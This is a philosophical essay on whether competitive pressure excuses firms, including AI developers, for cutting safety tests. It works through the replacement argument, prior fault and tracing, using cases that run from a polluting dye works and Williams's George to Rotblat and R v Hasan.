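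Hughes agrees that this is unfair to the honest firms. He thinks this unfairness defeats a common argument for obeying the law, which is that lawbreakers take unfair advantage of people who obey. An honest owner in this market must either treat others unfairly or suffer unfairness herself, and the argument doesn't establish which is worse. He still concludes that people must sometimes let their businesses fail rather than break the law, even if the law forbids something that would otherwise be harmless.

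Hughes's reasons are broadly Kantian. He assumes that people's rights to money and most other resources depend on law, and that nobody should act on reasoning that she couldn't consistently want others to use. Roughly, an owner who evades tax to save her business still wants everyone else to respect the laws that make its assets hers. Hughes limits his conclusion to laws that directly define who may use which resources. He allows that fairness or self-preservation may justify breaking other kinds of law. When a law supports a moral duty that exists anyway, he thinks whether anyone may break it depends on the weight of the duty. A law requiring safety tests is an example, because companies already have a duty not to endanger people carelessly.

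### A dye works on a polluted river

Suppose five dye works stand beside a river and sell the same dyes at the same price. Four dump untreated waste into the river, which makes people downstream ill, and no authority stops them. The fifth sells $50 million of dye a year. Its managers would like to treat its waste, but their customers won't pay more for clean production.

In one version of the case, the firm earns a profit of $2 million a year, or 4 percent of sales. Treating all its waste would cost $4 million a year, so it would lose $2 million a year, and its savings of $3 million would run out after eighteen months. Its rivals show no sign of stopping. If the firm's survival matters morally, the firm seems to have Silver and Garofalo's excuse.

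But suppose a filter would remove half the waste for $1 million a year. The firm could buy the filter and still make a profit of $1 million. It therefore did not need to dump all its waste, and the excuse covers at most the half that the filter would leave.

Whether it covers even that half should depend on how much harm the waste does. Silver and Garofalo's conditions set no limit on the harm a firm may do to survive, which is a serious gap. The judges who tried German industrialists after the war asked whether the crime was out of proportion to the threatened evil, and Kavka's restriction 4 imposes a similar test.

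If the remaining waste only gives some swimmers a mild rash, saving the livelihoods of 200 workers might outweigh that harm, and the dumping could be permissible. If the harm is slightly greater than the loss from closing, Kavka would say the dumping is wrong but that we might excuse the firm or reduce its punishment. If the waste kills children, the firm should close. In any of these cases, the firm may owe compensation to the people it harms, since Silver and Garofalo accept that even an excused firm can be liable to its victims.

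Suppose instead that the firm makes $6 million a year, or 12 percent of sales, and that full treatment costs $1 million. Its margin would fall to 10 percent. Its rivals would keep their 12 percent and could spend the difference on advertising or better machines.

That is a competitive disadvantage, and it is a net disadvantage if the firm has no other strengths to make up for it. Silver and Garofalo write that incurring a net disadvantage "threatens the firm's vital interests", which taken literally would excuse a firm that still made $5 million a year. But their necessity condition requires a setback that makes the firm unlikely to be able to secure its vital interests, and they also say that a small enough disadvantage doesn't excuse. The account makes more sense if a net disadvantage counts only as evidence that the firm's survival is in danger, and here that evidence is weak.

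Like Colburn's heavy drinker, the firm can use ruin as an excuse only when the next step would be fatal. Until then it can treat its waste, even if, as it might argue, two points a year add up because its rivals will use the money to take its customers.

### Who may blame the firm

Silver and Garofalo also argue that even if firms have no excuse, we may lack the standing to blame them. Standing is the right to blame, which someone can lose even though the wrongdoer deserves blame. A habitual liar, for example, has little standing to lecture a friend about honesty. Silver and Garofalo suggest that blaming firms is hypocritical because most of us, in their position, would also break moral rules to protect our vital interests. They also say that we are involved in what firms do, because we designed markets to be fierce, could foresee that firms would act wrongly in them, and benefit from the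 results. They conclude that our situation is equivalent to one in which firms have an excuse.

The two situations aren't equivalent, because some people still have the right to blame the firm that dumps its waste. A nine-year-old who gets ill from the river water had no part in designing the market. Another owner may have treated her waste until her dye works went bankrupt, which shows that she would not have done the same. Both can blame the firm. If it had a real excuse, it could offer that excuse to them too. The firm should also blame itself, whatever the rest of us may say.

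I can also blame the manager without hypocrisy, even if I would probably have dumped the waste in the same position. I should be modest about my own virtue and accept the same blame if I ever do it. I would be a hypocrite if I made an exception for myself. Lord Coleridge was not being hypocritical when he condemned Dudley and Stephens while admitting that judges often set standards they couldn't reach themselves.

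The argument from involvement has more force against governments and voters. A government that leaves dumping unregulated and taxes the profits has little standing to be outraged by it. But someone can set up a fierce contest without accepting everything the contestants do. The promoter of a boxing match, for example, can blame a boxer who hides metal in his gloves. If the promoter knew that nobody was checking the gloves, the injured opponent can blame both the promoter and the boxer who cheated.

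A society that loses the standing to blame firms still has the right to regulate them. Silver and Garofalo say that if competition in an industry leads to harms for which nobody can blame the firms, society may have to change the market, repair the damage or even take the industry into public ownership.

### The duty to seek common rules

A firm that says it would stop a wrongful practice if its rivals had to stop too can try to get that requirement imposed. According to Silver and Garofalo, Heath holds in his 2018 article that firms are excused only if they have lobbied for a system that would have prevented them from acting wrongly. One of his cases is the American pulp and paper industry around 2009, when a regulatory loophole rewarded mills for burning more fossil fuel. The mills burned more to avoid bankruptcy, although this clearly harmed the environment. On Heath's view, a mill could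 claim the excuse only if it had pressed the government to close the loophole.

This condition helps with his own objection to Kavka. We can't see whether a firm broke a rule in self-defence, but we can often find out what it asked legislators to do. Silver and Garofalo think lobbying is unlikely to cost enough to put a firm at a disadvantage, so competition will rarely excuse a firm for failing to lobby. The dye works might spend $50,000 a year asking for a limit on dumping, which it could afford even in the version where full treatment would ruin it.

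A firm can have selfish reasons to lobby for stricter rules. *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* (2018) describes a model in which a polluting firm invests in clean technology, then lobbies for strong environmental rules to take market share from a rival that hasn't invested. David Sacks and other critics suspect AI companies of something similar. But a limit on dumping protects the people downstream whatever the firm's motive. Whether the lobbying counts in the firm's favor should depend on whether the rule would actually prevent the harm, whether it would bind the firm itself, and whether the firm also pays a trade association to oppose it.

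Rivals could also agree to stop, but the law may prevent this. *Doing Good Together* (Claassen and Gerbrandy 2018) explains that a purely economic reading of competition law makes such agreements suspect, even when they serve workers or the environment, because they may raise prices. A firm that can't lawfully make such an agreement can still ask the government to permit one or to impose the same rule by law.

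But a firm has to do more than lobby. The dye works that can afford full treatment doesn't gain a right to dump its waste by campaigning against dumping.

### Whether a mission can be a vital interest

Some companies say that they exist to do more than make money. An AI developer might say that its mission is to make sure powerful AI benefits everyone, and that it can't be expected to sacrifice this mission by falling behind competitors. Silver and Garofalo allow for this excuse because they think a firm's vital interests may depend on its purpose. They mention Thomas Donaldson, who argues that firms in different industries suit different purposes, and Morrison and Mota, who say a firm's purpose is to "sustain the corporate mind", which at least requires the firm to survive.

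Companies write their own mission statements, so if every stated mission counted as a vital interest, a firm could turn almost any ambition into one by putting it in its charter. Silver and Garofalo already refuse to count an owner's life's work as a vital interest, and a company's mission should meet the same standard.

A mission to benefit the world also differs from survival in that someone else can achieve it. If two charities are looking for a malaria vaccine and one finds it, the other may have to close, but what it wanted has happened. Similarly, if a careful rival takes the lead in AI, a developer that wants AI to benefit everyone loses money and prestige, but its mission may still be doing well. The mission suffers only if the rival would do worse, and a developer that claims this is making the replacement argument rather than offering an excuse.

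Having a mission can even weaken a company's excuse of competitive pressure. If a developer says that safety is its purpose, releasing a half-tested model damages the interest it calls vital. Silver and Garofalo note that when a firm has social aims, accepting an apparent competitive disadvantage may serve its vital interests.

Still, competition may affect companies with high standards more than others. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) argue, using an economic model, that intense competition doesn't change how profitable suppliers behave but may lower the standards of non-profits and highly ethical suppliers. They see this as a possible reason to protect such suppliers in the market. This effect might explain why a company with a mission began to cut its tests. To excuse the company, we would need to know that it couldn't have pursued the same mission in second place, with fewer customers and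 all eight weeks of testing.

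## "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

A developer that justifies its decision by saying a less careful rival would otherwise win is using the replacement argument. People in many trades argue this way. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) mentions firms that sell weapons to dictators, doctors who overprescribe opioids and farmers who keep animals in cages. All of them can point to a competitor who would do the same.

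Someone who says she chose the better outcome can't also say that the choice wasn't hers. But if she was wrong about the rival, she can still plead an honest mistake, and the strength of that excuse depends on how carefully she checked.

Motives also matter less to this argument than they do to an excuse. According to the record on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI companies act partly on the thought "If we don't do it, somebody else will", and that they also want to make a great deal of money. If a company's work makes everyone safer, it may be permissible even if the founders did it for the money, although they would deserve less praise.

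The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. If we build it, we take the place of somebody who would build it worse.
3. The outcome is therefore better than if we had held back.
4. No other duty forbids us to build it.

If the rival is as careful as we are, the second step fails, and the argument shows at most that holding back is pointless. Krueger disputes the first step. He thinks governments could slow the race by controlling computer chips, because the most capable models require huge numbers of them.

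### George and the keener chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams tested this reasoning in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), in which he and the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart took opposite sides. Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, George's health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who has no scruples and will push the research ahead faster.

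Smart defended act-utilitarianism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* quotes a passage in which Williams says that, on this view, George should take the job. George's family would be better off, and the weapons would take longer to develop.

Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarises Williams's two objections to utilitarianism. The first is that it makes us responsible for too much, including what other people do. If George refuses and the keener chemist invents a deadlier gas, a utilitarian counts that against George. The second concerns integrity. George has built his life partly around opposing these weapons. If he has to give up that opposition whenever somebody else is ready to do worse, other people's plans determine what he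 does with his life.

Smart would reply that this is heartless. He accused his opponents of "rule worship", meaning that they would rather obey a rule than prevent suffering. The people the deadlier gas might kill have more at stake than George does, and his keeping his principles would be little comfort to them.

The integrity objection is a good reason to think that George is morally permitted to refuse the job, but it doesn't show that another chemist with the same doubts would be wrong to accept it. Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other example, an explorer called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting the other one himself, and Williams thought Jim probably should. So the objection supports an engineer's decision to resign even if her manager tells her that someone less careful will replace her. It is a weak objection to the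 work of a chief executive who has always wanted to build AI and gives up no principle by doing so.

George's case is also unusually favourable to the replacement argument, because there is only one job, and if George takes it, the keener chemist doesn't get it. But if the keener chemist then finds a post at another weapons laboratory, George has added a second chemist to the research instead of replacing the first. A new AI company usually adds to the work in the same way, since it doesn't fill a vacancy that would otherwise have gone to a rival.

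The argument also limits what George may do once he has the job. He took it because he would work more slowly than the other man. If he starts working weekends to win a promotion, he loses that justification. Likewise, a developer that entered the race because it would be more careful can't use that reason to defend releasing a model with half the tests done, unless it is still being more careful than the rival would have been.

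### Small differences and no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined arguments of this kind in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*. He thought that most of us don't take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but that it is very hard to challenge if we judge decisions by their consequences. He accepted the consequentialist conclusion that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but thought that people often claim to make no difference when they are making a small one.

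Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains several of these mistakes. One is what Glover called a size illusion, in which someone concludes that her donation won't do any good because it won't end a famine, although it might save a person's life. AI leaders can make the same mistake about risk. Suppose a company adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people. That amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, even though the increase sounds negligible.

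In another of his examples, a hundred villagers each have a lunch of a hundred baked beans. A hundred bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every plate. All the villagers go hungry, but each bandit might say he has harmed nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of a single bean. Glover concluded that we should charge each bandit with his share of the harm, which is one whole lunch.

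This doesn't answer the replacement argument. Suppose another bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who drops out. A bandit who joins the raid does a lunch's worth of harm, but he wouldn't prevent that harm by staying home. If only consequences matter, he does nothing wrong by taking the beans, unless his refusal would have had some further effect.

Glover thought refusals often have further effects. In what he called a spiral, a small change leads to larger ones, as when a party loses a few voters and then loses others who no longer think it can win. He also wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". An engineer who resigns from an AI company may be easy to replace, but her resignation may make it easier for the next engineer to object.

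If everyone believed that harmful acts are permissible when they make no difference, people would use this to rationalise terrible behaviour. Glover considered whether those who accept the principle should keep it to themselves. AI companies can't do that, since they use the argument to defend themselves in public, where their rivals can copy it. If two rivals each say they are the safer one, at least one of them is mistaken, and neither is well placed to tell which.

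### Replacement in a market

Sellers often say that if they behave well, they will lose their customers to a seller who behaves badly. Dewatripont and Tirole used a mathematical model to find out when this is true. They assume that sellers care about both profit and the consequences of their actions. Customers may prefer the less ethical product, as when a patient wants opioids that he doesn't need.

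Each supplier in the model chooses a price and a level of care. Being slightly more careful has three effects on each unit sold:

- It raises the cost of production by c′.
- It lowers the price that customers will pay by φ′.
- It prevents harm worth W′, which the supplier counts at a rate α relative to its own profit.

The supplier does best at the level of care where αW′ = c′ + φ′. These amounts are all per unit, so the number of customers doesn't appear in the equation, and neither does the strength of the competition. So, on Dewatripont and Tirole's assumptions, fiercer competition doesn't make suppliers less ethical.

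For example, suppose patients will pay a doctor $3 less per visit if she refuses to prescribe unnecessary opioids, and she values the harm she prevents at $4 per visit. She can cut her fee by $3 and keep her patients, so no careless doctor replaces her. She is better off by her own standards, whether she has two competitors or fifty. With fifty competitors, she would lose patients faster if she refused the opioids without cutting her fee. But competition has also lowered fees, so she earns less from each patient and has less to gain by prescribing the opioids. In the model, these two effects cancel exactly.

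The result holds only if the supplier's concern about harm and the cost of extra care both grow in proportion to its sales, and the supplier is free to change its price. If a regulator fixes doctors' fees, they can't offer discounts, so more competition for patients who want opioids will make them less careful.

Suppliers with very high standards may also be unable to cut their prices enough to keep their customers. Suppose each visit costs the doctor $30 to provide. If careless doctors charge $50, she can charge $47 and still make a profit. But if competition has brought their fee down to $31, she would have to charge $28 and lose $2 on every visit. She must then lower her standards, lose patients or find a donor. Non-profits have the same problem because they already charge close to cost. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when competition for such customers is intense enough, every supplier's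 standards fall to those of the least ethical for-profit supplier. A single for-profit company can cause this in a market that previously had only non-profits.

Some experiments fit the model. Dewatripont and Tirole describe one by Bartling and colleagues in which sellers set a price and chose between a clean product and a cheaper polluting one. Adding competition didn't reduce the sellers' concern for the people the pollution harmed. In an experiment by Falk and colleagues, people could give up €10 to save a mouse that would otherwise be killed. Many more kept the money when the mouse would survive only if all eight members of a group gave up theirs. The group members had no price to adjust, and each had good reason to think the mouse would die anyway.

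The model fits the AI race less well. Safety testing costs about the same however many customers a developer has. If testing costs $8 million, it adds 80 cents per customer for a company with 10 million customers, but $4 for one that competition has left with 2 million. Competition could therefore reduce testing even if developers care about consequences. The harm does not always grow with sales either, since one criminal with access to a model might do more damage than a million ordinary users. The model also leaves out the advantage of being first, which many AI companies say they are racing for.

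The claim that customers would have gone to a worse company still has a gap. The developer in the eight-week case could have finished its tests and offered customers a discount for waiting. If it could afford the discount, it chose to keep the money. If it couldn't, it has a better argument, but it still needs to show that the rival's model was more dangerous than its own.

### Joining a rival or displacing one

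In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Samin says that many people who work on AI at Anthropic would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Samin thinks they are wrong and urges them to think for themselves. One of his critics asked him to imagine an employee who puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI, an AI that can do roughly anything a person can, and at 30% if another company does. To that employee, building it at Anthropic might look like the safer choice.

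The reply was that, besides these numbers, we need to know how likely Anthropic is to be first and whether the other companies would then stop. Suppose Anthropic is first and another company builds AGI afterwards. If the two risks are independent, the chance of surviving both is 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5%. The total risk is then 40.5%, compared with 30% from the other company alone. The first system might help make the second safer, but that claim needs its own evidence.

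Racing can also make each company less careful. In another invented example, a rival alone carries an 8% risk of disaster, and we alone would carry 5%. If both of us race, the risk is 10%, because each company hurries. Let d be the chance that our entry makes the rival drop out. Then the risk if we enter, in per cent, is

5d + 10(1 − d) = 10 − 5d.

The risk is 8% if we stay out, so entering lowers it only if d is greater than 0.4. At d = 0.2, entering raises the risk to 9%, even though we are safer than the rival. At d = 0.6, it lowers the risk to 7%. A founder who compares only the 5% with the 8% assumes that d equals 1, as it did for George.

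The founder's estimate of her own company's safety also matters. If we would actually carry a 7% risk on our own, entry helps only when d is greater than two-thirds. If we are no safer than the rival, entry can't help, even if we are certain to displace the rival.

A company might instead make its rival more careful, as Amodei hopes to do with his "Race to the Top". If its example and research lowered the risk from 10% to 7% with both companies racing, entry would be worthwhile even if the rival never dropped out. But this is a claim about influence, so the company would have to show what its rivals changed because of it, not just that it is safer than they are.

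In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, says a narrow advantage is not enough either. He thinks benefits only 1.1 times the costs don't justify imposing a serious risk on others, since the estimates may be wrong. He suggests that benefits ten times the costs might, and he wants independent people to review the case. At d = 0.45, our entry would lower the risk from 8% to 7.75%, and nobody can estimate these quantities precisely enough to rely on a difference of a quarter of a percentage point.

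### Exceptions for careful builders

Even if the estimates favour entry, the fourth step of the argument requires that no other duty forbids it. In the discussion under Samin's post, one participant argued that building a machine that could cause human extinction is wrong, even for someone slightly more likely to stop in time. He gave the example of an assassin who plans to kill two people but will spare one if you kill the other. Killing the other would save a life, but you should still be prosecuted for murder.

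A critic answered that he judges actions by their consequences, especially when extinction is at stake. He also pointed out that ordinary morality allows exceptions to its rules. For example, we may expose people to risks they have accepted, and he thought Allied soldiers were right to kill Nazi soldiers. He proposed another exception, that you may take actions that add some risk of their own if a disaster may well happen anyway and you can make it less likely, even after allowing for your biases.

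Smart would call the rule against building such machines rule worship, but he objects to people who follow a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good. The participant who defended the rule said that people are bad at predicting all the consequences of their actions and make better decisions when they follow firm rules. This applies to a founder who estimates d, because she is guessing how a rival will behave years from now and gains money and power if the guess favours her.

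The critic also drew an analogy to a surgeon, who may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The other replied that the surgeon needs the patient's consent. This seems to me the strongest point against the proposed exception, because the people an AI company endangers haven't consented to the risk, and many have never heard of it.

The defender of the rule did suggest how a company might move closer to an acceptable position. It would announce loudly that its product could destroy the world, ask the public to shut down the whole industry, and lobby seriously for that. Another participant compared this to asking for consent. Samin similarly said that if Anthropic's leaders believe in such risks, they should ask the US government to stop everyone, including Anthropic. Employees of frontier developers asked for less in a statement they signed in July 2026, which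 called for the means to slow AI development but not for a ban.

A public warning gives other people a chance to stop the company and keeps the company from misleading them about the danger. But people who fail to stop something haven't necessarily agreed to it. A legislature may be slow or divided, and most of the people at risk live in countries that have no say over an American company. The replacement argument is therefore strongest when a company has good evidence that it will displace a worse builder, has let outsiders check that evidence, and is openly asking governments to restrain it along with everyone else.

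### Rotblat's reason for leaving

Even a good replacement argument can stop applying. In 1944 the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany would not, and he left.

Rotblat could leave the project without deciding that joining had been a mistake, because he had joined to keep Hitler from being the only one with the bomb, and that reason no longer applied. Most of his colleagues stayed, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which was nowhere near having one. People have defended those bombings by arguing that they ended the war sooner. Whether or not they are right, that argument is different from Rotblat's reason for joining.

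His departure didn't stop the bomb, so someone might call it futile. But a person who does dangerous work only to prevent something worse needs a new reason to continue once that danger has passed, and the fact that the work will go on without him isn't one.

Saunders hopes that he would have resigned as Rotblat did. He also quotes Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible and later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing." Saunders thinks the Allies might have found out sooner that Germany wasn't close. He concludes that anyone in a race should keep checking how close the rival is and write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. These could include a lead so large that there is no need to hurry, or a change in either side that makes it less important who wins. He doesn't expect an AI company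 to stop all its work, but it could stop making its models more capable and work on making them more reliable.

In the invented race, suppose the founders estimated d at 0.6, so that entering would lower the risk from 8% to 7%. Two years later the rival has raised more money and shows no sign of leaving. The founders now put d at 0.1, which makes the risk with both companies in the race 9.5%. Entering may have been reasonable on the evidence they had, but by the same argument they should now leave, provided that leaving would bring the risk back down to 8%. It might not, because the rival may have learned from their models and hired their staff. If the risk would be 9.7% without them, they have a reason to remain, but only because their own entry made the rival more dangerous.

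## Pressure that competitors create for themselves and for each other

A company that made its rival more dangerous by entering the competition helped create the pressure it later complains about. If it was to blame for doing so, its entry is a case of prior fault, meaning earlier conduct by which an agent culpably created the pressure it now offers as an excuse.

Prior fault matters only when the plea would otherwise succeed, so the eight-week case needs a change. Suppose finishing its tests really would force the developer to close in April, because a loan it took a year ago lets the lenders withdraw unless the new model is on sale by the end of March. In March, the chief executive who signed the loan agreement may have no acceptable alternative to releasing early, but she had several when she signed.

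### Putting oneself in the way of a threat

Under the Model Penal Code, a defendant loses the defence of duress if she recklessly put herself in a situation where a threat was probable, meaning she knowingly took the risk without a good enough reason. If she was only negligent, because she should have seen the risk but didn't, she loses the defence only for offences where negligence is enough for guilt. Hawaii adopted both rules. New York's statute denies the defence only to people who exposed themselves to the threat intentionally or recklessly.

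The code's rule on necessity is more lenient than its rule on duress. Suppose a camper recklessly starts a wildfire, then burns a neighbour's field to keep the fire from reaching a village. He can still plead necessity if prosecutors charge him with burning the field on purpose, but not if they charge him with an offence that requires only recklessness. Someone who recklessly joins a violent gang and then steals under threat loses the defence of duress altogether, even though theft is an intentional crime and she was only reckless when she joined.

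English law is stricter still. In the House of Lords case *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), Hasan was a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. Her boyfriend, Frank Sullivan, had a reputation as a violent drug dealer. Hasan said that Sullivan talked about murders he had committed, then ambushed him outside his home and ordered him to burgle a house, threatening to harm him and his family if he refused. The trial judge asked the jury, among other things, whether Hasan had voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew threats were likely. The jury convicted him, and he received a nine-year prison sentence.

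The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, partly because the judge hadn't asked whether Hasan foresaw threats to make him commit that type of crime. The House of Lords restored it. E-Law Resources' *R v Hasan* quotes Lord Bingham as saying that people who start or continue associating with criminals can't plead duress if they know, or "ought reasonably to know", that those criminals may compel them to do things. The rule applies even if they don't foresee being made to commit a crime. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018) cites an earlier case, *R v Fitzpatrick*, which applied the same idea to someone who willingly joins an illegal organisation but later stays against their will.

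Lord Bingham's main reason for his rule was that the law should discourage people from associating with known criminals. That reason doesn't apply to AI companies, because starting one is legal and often useful. But his rule still suggests asking whether a company chose to stay in the race after it understood the pressure, and how precisely its leaders had to foresee what the pressure would make them do.

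The loan raises a further problem, similar to one in another case in the Crown Prosecution Service guidance. A man named Cole borrowed from a loan shark who threatened him and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid the money. Cole robbed several building societies to get it. The Court of Appeal rejected his plea of duress because the loan shark had demanded money but never told him to commit robbery. The developer's lenders likewise want a model on sale by the end of March but haven't told anyone to skip safety tests. If the developer could have met the deadline with a modest, fully tested update to its old model, the loan doesn't explain why it released the new one.

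### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Philosophers use the word "tracing" for blaming someone for an act she couldn't avoid, on the grounds that it resulted from an earlier act she could have avoided. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2009) gives the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. His reflexes are too poor for him to avoid the accident, but he is still responsible for it because he could control how much he drank and should have known what might happen. Tracing therefore requires that the agent was in control at the earlier moment and was able to foresee the result.

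Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, objects to tracing blame back to an earlier choice, because people often couldn't have foreseen the result. In one of his cases, Jeff notices at 15 that rude boys seem to attract girls, and deliberately makes himself rude. It works, and he stays that way. Decades later, as a middle manager, he has to tell a group of long-serving employees that they have lost their jobs, and he does it brutally. Most of us blame him. But if he can no longer behave any better, we have to trace the blame back to the teenager, who could hardly have foreseen these dismissals. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, change our view of what a responsible person has to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

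Fischer and Tognazzini reply that the teenager didn't need to foresee anything so specific. He couldn't have known that he would dismiss those people on that day, or perhaps even that he would ever dismiss anyone, but they think it is enough that he could have known he would treat some people badly if he became rude. The House of Lords similarly held that Hasan didn't have to foresee a burglary.

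Vargas suggests changing the case so that Jeff thinks he is becoming cool and doesn't see what is bad about it. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that Jeff should still have expected to treat people poorly, whatever he called it. A company's founders can deceive themselves in much the same way, by promoting whoever releases products fastest and calling this ambition. If nobody on the staff knows how to hold a model back five years later, the founders may say they never chose to be careless, but they could have foreseen this result of rewarding only speed.

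Fischer and Tognazzini's reply needs a limit, though, because almost any harm is foreseeable if we describe it vaguely enough. Someone who buys a car can foresee that she may one day hurt somebody, but that doesn't make her responsible for an accident caused by a hidden fault in the brakes. The description should at least mention the kind of wrong we blame the person for. For the developer's chief executive to be responsible, she needs to have been able to foresee that the loan might push her to release a model before it was safe, but not which rival would appear or which tests she would skip.

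Fischer and Tognazzini also doubt that Jeff has lost his self-control, since we normally assume that even a thoroughly unpleasant person can restrain himself. We should be just as doubtful when companies say they can no longer slow down. If the developer's lenders would have accepted a later date for a higher interest rate, the chief executive still had an acceptable alternative in March. We could then blame her directly for the release, without tracing the blame back to the loan.

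### Judging the two choices separately

Tracing keeps the blame on the later act. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, proposed that courts instead allow the defence for that act and punish the defendant for having caused the conditions in which he needed it. The punishment would depend on what he intended or foresaw when he caused them.

Suppose a man who hates his neighbour starts a wildfire near a village so that he will have to burn the neighbour's field to stop it. If the law refused him the defence of necessity, it would require him to let the village burn. Under Robinson's proposal, he acts rightly when he burns the field but is guilty of destroying it because he started the wildfire for that purpose.

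Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no theoretical puzzle here, because a person can be culpable at one time and innocent at a later one. Robinson found the practical problems harder. The statutes he drafted raised difficulties of complexity and proof, and his most promising solutions ran into constitutional objections. Judging a company this way also requires finding out what its leaders expected years ago, though dated records such as loan agreements and board minutes can help.

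The two approaches can lead to different verdicts. Two chief executives might sign identical loans with equal carelessness. One company's engineers finish early by luck, so the company completes its tests before the deadline. The other company falls behind and releases a half-tested model. The two executives are equally to blame if we judge only the signing, but under tracing the second is also responsible for a dangerous release.

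Robinson's approach works best when the later act protects someone who had no part in causing the danger. The villagers didn't start the wildfire, so they shouldn't lose their homes just to punish the man. But the early release mainly protects the developer and its investors, and it leaves strangers worse off. It seems fairer for the people who agreed to the loan to bear its cost. This may be why the Model Penal Code treats duress more severely than necessity, since someone who pleads duress may have saved only herself.

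The developer's employees are somewhere in between, because they didn't sign the loan agreement and the company's closure would hurt them. But their employer's bad borrowing doesn't increase whatever the public owes them, and the company could have set money aside to pay them if it closed.

### Innocent, negligent and deliberate entry

Taking a loan is only one of the choices that expose a company to pressure. The first is entering the race. How much entering counts against the company depends on what its founders knew and why they went ahead.

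Some founders enter a race innocently. Suppose a small firm translates technical manuals, and ten years later its researchers discover that the same methods produce a powerful general-purpose model. Several richer companies rush to copy it. The founders are not at fault for entering the race, because nobody could have expected them to foresee it. That excuse stops applying once they understand the race, because they then choose to stay in it each time they borrow more money or announce another release date.

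Others enter negligently. They see that rivals exist but never ask what will happen if one of them gets close, and they spend everything they raise on larger models. The pressure then surprises them, though they should have foreseen it. They may have a partial excuse, since failing to think ahead is usually less bad than knowingly endangering people, but they can't say that the emergency simply happened to them.

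Competitive pressure is less of an excuse for someone who knowingly chose to work under it. A founder might raise money by telling investors that second place will be worth nothing and that whichever company tests most slowly will lose. She has predicted the pressure and agreed to work under it. So has a founder who enters because she thinks the existing companies are reckless, and she can't claim to be surprised by their recklessness. The worst case is a chief executive who accepts a tight deadline so that she can later tell her safety staff she has no choice. The deadline doesn't excuse her at all, because she accepted it to get her way.

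But the founders may have been justified in entering, if they had good evidence that they would displace a more dangerous company, as in the replacement argument. Agule, in *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song*, thinks that tracing goes wrong in cases like this. His example is Homer's Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering the ship towards them. Suppose a sailor falls overboard and Odysseus can't help him. Agule would say that Odysseus is unlucky but not blameworthy, because he had good reason to incapacitate himself. He argues that we should reject tracing because it would expose Odysseus to blame.

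A defender of tracing can avoid that result by tracing blame only to an earlier act that was itself wrong. Dan had no good reason to get drunk before driving, but Odysseus had a good reason to be tied up. Prior fault already includes this condition, since it requires that the agent culpably brought about the pressure. So if the developer's founders were right to enter, entering doesn't by itself take away an excuse they would otherwise have.

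The founders still had to plan for what they could foresee. Odysseus didn't trust himself to resist the Sirens, so he told his crew to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go, then blocked their ears with wax. The founders could have refused any loan that required a fixed release date, or given the head of safety the power to delay a model. They could also have kept a reserve. If the company spends $5 million a week, it needs $40 million to survive eight weeks without new revenue. Founders who foresaw the pressure and did none of this were at fault, even if they were right to enter.

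### When each company points at the other

Now suppose that neither company has a dangerous loan. The developer says it cut its tests because the rival was about to release, and the rival says the same about the developer. If both excuses succeed, nobody is to blame for exposing the public to two half-tested models.

In *Responsibility Voids*, Braham and van Hees (2011) discuss outcomes of this kind in committees, where the members together bring about something for which none of them is individually responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), they hold a person responsible for an outcome under roughly three conditions: she is capable of moral choice, her conduct contributed causally to the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing.

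Both companies meet the first two conditions, if a company can be a moral agent. Whether there is a void depends on the third. Each company controlled only its own release, so neither could ensure that both finished their tests. But either could have prevented the outcome in which both cut them, by finishing its own. So there is a void only if finishing alone was more than we could reasonably ask of either company. If each would merely have lost customers for a few months, each had an acceptable alternative, and both are to blame, neither any less because the other did the same.

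If finishing alone really did threaten to ruin both the developer and its rival, the order of events matters. Suppose the rival planned to release in the summer, but moved its date forward after the developer announced in January that it would release a model in March. If the developer then says the rival left it no choice, it is citing pressure that its own announcement created. The rival has the better excuse, unless it had done something similar the year before.

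Sometimes neither company provokes the other by moving first. Both may secretly settle on March because each expects the other to hurry. Each is acting on a guess, and we can ask how good its evidence was and whether it tried to get more.

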